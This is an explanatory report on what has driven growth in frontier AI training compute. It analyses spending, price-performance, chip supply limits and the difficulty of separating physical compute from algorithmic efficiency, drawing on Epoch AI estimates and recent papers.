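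Across 41 frontier models, costs grew 2.4x a year from 2016 to the end of 2023 (90% interval 2.0x to 2.9x). Estimates based on cloud rental prices show almost the same growth, 2.5x a year, but put the cost of each model roughly twice as high. Neither figure includes staff costs, which made up 29–49% of the full development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail.

Training compute is dollars multiplied by FLOP per dollar. If price-performance grew about 1.37x a year, close to the rate that the paper assumes for depreciation, training compute should have grown

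2.4 × 1.37 ≈ 3.3x a year.

Measured physical compute grew 4.2x a year. In orders of magnitude, higher spending explains 61% of that growth and better price-performance explains 22%. Neither explains the remaining 17%, which is a factor of about 1.27x a year.

Since the formula is true by definition, the mismatch must come from the numbers in it. The cost trend starts in 2016 and the 4.2x trend in 2018, and the two cover different models. The costs of models trained on TPUs are also especially uncertain. Google had never sold these chips, so Cottier and colleagues estimated their cost from manufacturing expenses and the prices of comparable GPUs. Without those models, costs grew 3.0x a year, and 3.0 × 1.37 is 4.1x, close to the 4.2x trend. This is suggestive at best, since it leaves only 22 models, whose compute may not have grown 4.2x a year.

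Lower precision could also close the gap. The 1.37x rate describes 32-bit arithmetic, but developers moved to 16 bits during these years. The gap of 1.27x a year compounds to about sevenfold over eight years, slightly less than the average eightfold gain from 16-bit tensor cores. Higher utilisation would also raise FLOP per dollar. But chips made up only 44% of the average training cost, so if servers, networking and electricity improved more slowly, total FLOP per dollar rose less than FLOP per dollar spent on chips.

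Comparing cost and compute for the same models avoids most of these mismatches. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 cost $2 million to train in 2020 and Grok 4 cost $500 million in 2025. The cost rose 250-fold and the compute about 1,600-fold, so each dollar bought about 6.5 times as many operations. Spending grew 2.9x per year and FLOP per dollar grew 1.44x per year. Spending accounts for 75% of the growth in compute, or between 70% and 80% because the costs are coarsely rounded. Two models can't establish a trend, but the result is close to the split from the larger samples.

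Costs have grown faster in recent data. Epoch AI now estimates that they grow 3.5x a year. Multiplying that by the 1.37x yearly gain in compute per dollar gives compute growth of 4.8x a year, close to Epoch's 5x estimate for frontier language models since 2020.

### Which sources of growth can continue?

Longer training will probably be the first source of growth to stop contributing. If a run takes years, its chips and methods are out of date before it finishes, and competitors release several models in the meantime. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* assumes that runs much longer than a year are impractical. Frontier runs were lengthening by about 1.4x a year and at that rate would reach the limit around 2029. Even a three-year limit would postpone the date only to 2031.

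In the same analysis, training compute for frontier language models grew 4.8x a year from 2020, partly because training runs got longer. If every run had lasted exactly one year, growth would have been 3.2x a year.

Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, if manufacturers can supply them. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Dividing 2.5 by the 1.49x growth in price-performance gives spending growth of about 1.7x a year, which matches the roughly 70% annual rise in capital spending at the largest cloud companies. There are weak signs of a further slowdown, but they may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not appeared in sales recorded up to July 2026.

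Pilz and colleagues expected power to become the main constraint on AI supercomputers. They projected that the leading system of June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. However, developers can spread a training run over several sites, as they did for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. So far, the largest systems have grown faster than the trend. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips of the H100 generation. Growth of 2.5x a year would have brought the record to the equivalent of about 900,000 H100s by November 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had reached 1.5 million.

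Frontier developers can also increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows, by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's central estimates for the five leading developers add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s in use at the end of 2025. The world had the equivalent of perhaps 12 to 16 million in operation, depending on how long buyers take to install new chips, so the five developers' share was between 38% and 51%. Their share probably rose in 2026. Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

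A developer's rising share of the world's compute can add to growth only temporarily. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples. They reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. A developer can postpone the limit by giving one training run more of its own chips, but that would leave fewer for customers or research. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments.

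Once frontier developers use most of the world's AI chips, they can keep quadrupling their compute each year only if the world's supply also quadruples. With price-performance improving 1.49x a year, spending would have to grow 2.7x a year. The industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Three more years at that rate would take it to about $19 trillion, between a sixth and a fifth of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that spending could grow this much only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy.

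## How do physical growth and algorithmic progress combine, and can they be told apart?

Common estimates imply that effective compute has grown by a factor of about 13 to 25 a year. Training compute for frontier models grew 4.2x a year from 2018 to 2024. If algorithmic efficiency grew 3x a year, effective compute grew

4.2 × 3 = 12.6x a year.

Physical compute growth of 4.2x a year is 0.623 orders of magnitude, and algorithmic efficiency growth of 3x a year is 0.477. Together they make 1.100, so physical compute supplied 57% of the growth in effective compute. If algorithmic efficiency grew 6x a year instead, effective compute grew about 25x a year and the physical share was 0.623 ÷ 1.401, or 44%. Which factor contributed more therefore depends on the efficiency estimate, which is much less certain than the compute estimate.

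### Where the 3x and the 6x come from

The lower rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. The paper uses a statistical model to relate a language model's performance to its parameters, training data and date, and treats any improvement not explained by size or data as algorithmic progress. It estimated that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8x efficiency gain per year. Over roughly the same period, physical compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude and efficiency by a little over four, so physical compute contributed about 62% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude.

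Anson Ho, who worked on that study, reviews its weaknesses in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. With updated data, its 95% interval runs from 1.5x to 64x a year. The study also assumes all developers have equally good methods at any date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill argues that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth could be as much as nine times slower.

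The higher rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Models quickly master most benchmarks, so no single test can track progress for long. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Models from the same family share a training recipe, so b is the same for all of them and the differences between them reveal k. Three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models each, gave an average k of 0.168. Using that value, Ho and colleagues worked out b for the other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

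This result depends heavily on k. A lower k means that extra compute brings less benefit, so better algorithms must explain more of the observed progress. The Llama 2 models have a k of 0.20, which implies algorithmic growth of 4x a year, while the Llama 3.1 models have a k of 0.12, which implies 20x. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Their full range is 1x to 50x.

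| Algorithmic estimate | Growth in A per year | Growth in E per year | Physical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 3x | 12.6x | 57% |
| Benchmark scale, k from Llama 2 | 4x | 17x | 51% |
| Benchmark scale, average k | 6x | 25x | 44% |
| Ho's informal guess, 2026 | 10x | 42x | 38% |
| Benchmark scale, k from Llama 3.1 | 20x | 84x | 32% |

Ho's guess of 10x includes post-training and has an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. One of the more direct comparisons in his essay is between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025. They used about the same training compute, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho uses the size of the improvement to calculate algorithmic growth of 2x to 5x a year.

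"Algorithmic" may be the wrong word for much of this progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so growth of 10x a year would make the later model about a million times more efficient. Their designs don't differ nearly enough to explain that. Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better data, including synthetic data from stronger models. If so, some of the measured efficiency gain comes from compute that developers used on other models.

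### Catching up is faster than advancing

Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, used models from 2023 to 2025 to track how quickly the least training compute used to reach a given score on a benchmark index fell. The median decline was 16x a year, and a weighted average gave about 60x. Results for individual scores ranged from 2x to 30,000x, which suggests the method is fragile.

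A critic replied that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Scher reran the analysis without them, which left the median at 16x and lowered the average to 44x. The critic withdrew the objection but still thought the estimates were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks. Both agreed that 3x was too low for this kind of progress. Scher's overall estimate is 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

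These figures describe how little compute developers need to reproduce an existing capability. Those developers can train on the outputs of stronger models and copy published methods, which a developer at the frontier can't do to the same extent. Multiplying 16x or 60x by the growth of the largest training runs would therefore overstate how fast effective compute grows at the frontier.

### Algorithms that work better at scale

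Treating C and A as separate factors assumes that an algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Ho and colleagues make this assumption because they lack the data to test it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested it with experiments on small models.

They first changed individual components of a small transformer, such as its optimiser and the way it represents word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to transformers from LSTMs (an older type of network), gives 21.7x, but the combined gain was only 7.9x.

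Next, they trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The benefit from improvements to the transformer since 2017 almost didn't change with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023:

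- Switching from LSTMs to early transformers saved a factor of 352.
- Increasing data and parameters in equal proportion, instead of favouring parameters, saved a factor of 3.7.
- Improvements that don't depend on scale saved a factor of 2.6.

Together, these changes give a total gain of about 3,360x from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1x a year. The first two account for 88% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies a total of 22,000x, so a factor of about 6.5 remains unexplained. For a developer using 10¹⁶ FLOP, total progress might be only 20x.

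If the proportion of compute that algorithms save depends on scale, the rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the algorithm or year used as the baseline. Suppose a developer already uses transformers and discovers nothing new, but increases its training compute 4.1x a year. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation implies that its efficiency relative to LSTMs still grows about 1.63x a year, because the transformer's advantage increases with scale. Its efficiency relative to earlier transformers doesn't grow. With LSTMs as the baseline, effective compute grows 4.1 × 1.63 = 6.7x a year, and the usual calculation attributes 26% of that growth to algorithms, even though all of it would stop if physical compute stopped growing.

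The exact numbers are doubtful. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in scaling between the two architectures by 25% either way, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. But the experiments didn't cover better data or post-training. Epoch AI also points out that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which scale dependence can't easily explain.

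### How much does scale dependence bias the estimates?

Davidson considers this problem because it bears on a software intelligence explosion, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve AI algorithms while the supply of chips stays roughly fixed. In his hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. If developers discover the design while their runs are small and measure its benefit after scaling up, they will attribute the whole gain to the algorithm, even though part of it came from the increase in compute.

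Davidson argues that the bias is small if companies measure efficiency every few months, because compute doesn't grow much between measurements. In his hypothetical example, which uses a longer interval of one year, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the measured efficiency gain is 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵), or 3.3x.

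To remove the effect of scale, the company would train a model with its 2026 methods on only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5x. About a quarter of the measured gain, in orders of magnitude, depended on the larger training run.

This reply applies to estimates that companies make over short intervals, and Davidson is guessing that companies work this way. It is less reassuring about historical studies that compare methods a decade apart, because compute grew by many orders of magnitude in between. He asks companies to publish the figures needed to make the correction.

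### Compute as an input to research

Even if every algorithm worked equally well at every scale, physical compute would still influence algorithmic progress, because researchers need it for experiments. In practice, they can't run all of these experiments at small scale. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

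C leaves out these experiments, which used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If a company keeps its final runs the same size while expanding its experiments, C stays flat and A rises, even though the extra chips helped produce the rise.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this relationship:

software progress ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research compute⁰·⁴⁵.

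Labour here includes work by AI systems. With labour constant, four times as much research compute makes progress about 1.9 times as fast (4⁰·⁴⁵). Roughly tripling labour alone would give the same speed-up. METR had estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand its research compute as its researchers became more productive. Allowing for such an expansion reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on this equation.

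A slowdown in compute could therefore reduce both factors. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, models algorithmic progress as a result of compute investment. In that model, the length of tasks AI systems can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth of compute. If this model is right, a forecaster who slows C but leaves A on its old trend would predict too much progress.

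In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose using the same relationship to slow AI development. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on the share of compute that companies use to improve capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

C also includes some software innovation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that keeping utilisation steady takes a lot of engineering as chips get faster and clusters get larger. If engineers succeed, the company trains larger models, and outsiders record growth in compute but no algorithmic progress.

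### Anthropic's small training runs

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of that year's Claude models used at most 10²⁶ FLOP, which supports this view. Sam McCandlish also credited better algorithms with a large part of the recent gains, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

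The bound doesn't cover every model. If Anthropic used larger models to produce training data for the others, part of the apparent efficiency would again come from compute used elsewhere. Even so, the disclosure is hard to reconcile with the view that recent progress came mainly from ever larger final training runs.

Reinforcement learning explains some of the capability gains that pretraining loss doesn't capture. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149. The evaluation settings varied, so small differences in these scores may not mean much. Still, an efficiency estimate based only on pretraining loss would miss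 most of the improvement from GPT-4.5 to o3.

Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This fits his view of algorithmic progress if much of that progress came from experiments. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about 4x a year, so modest final training runs don't show that it could have made the same progress with few chips.

### Why did OpenAI's pretraining loss fall faster?

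OpenAI's loss record poses the same problem in a single series of models. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the record and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. According to Radar Digital, the second rate could be four to ten times the first. Measures of capability did not accelerate as much.

Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. Some of this pattern could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. It used a small set of text from its own codebase, so the results may not represent other kinds of text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, and the figures may not correct for this.

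If the acceleration is real, one possible explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. It could also use the chips it had acquired in the meantime. The sudden drop would then reflect the delayed use of steady progress, so neither factor needs to have sped up in 2026.

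Knowing the pretraining compute of each of the 13 models would help test this explanation. To separate the factors, OpenAI could also publish scaling curves for its 2025 and 2026 methods, measured on the same text. The 2025 curve would show how much of the fall in loss could have come from larger runs alone. The gap between the curves at equal compute would show how much the 2026 methods added, and whether their advantage grew with scale.
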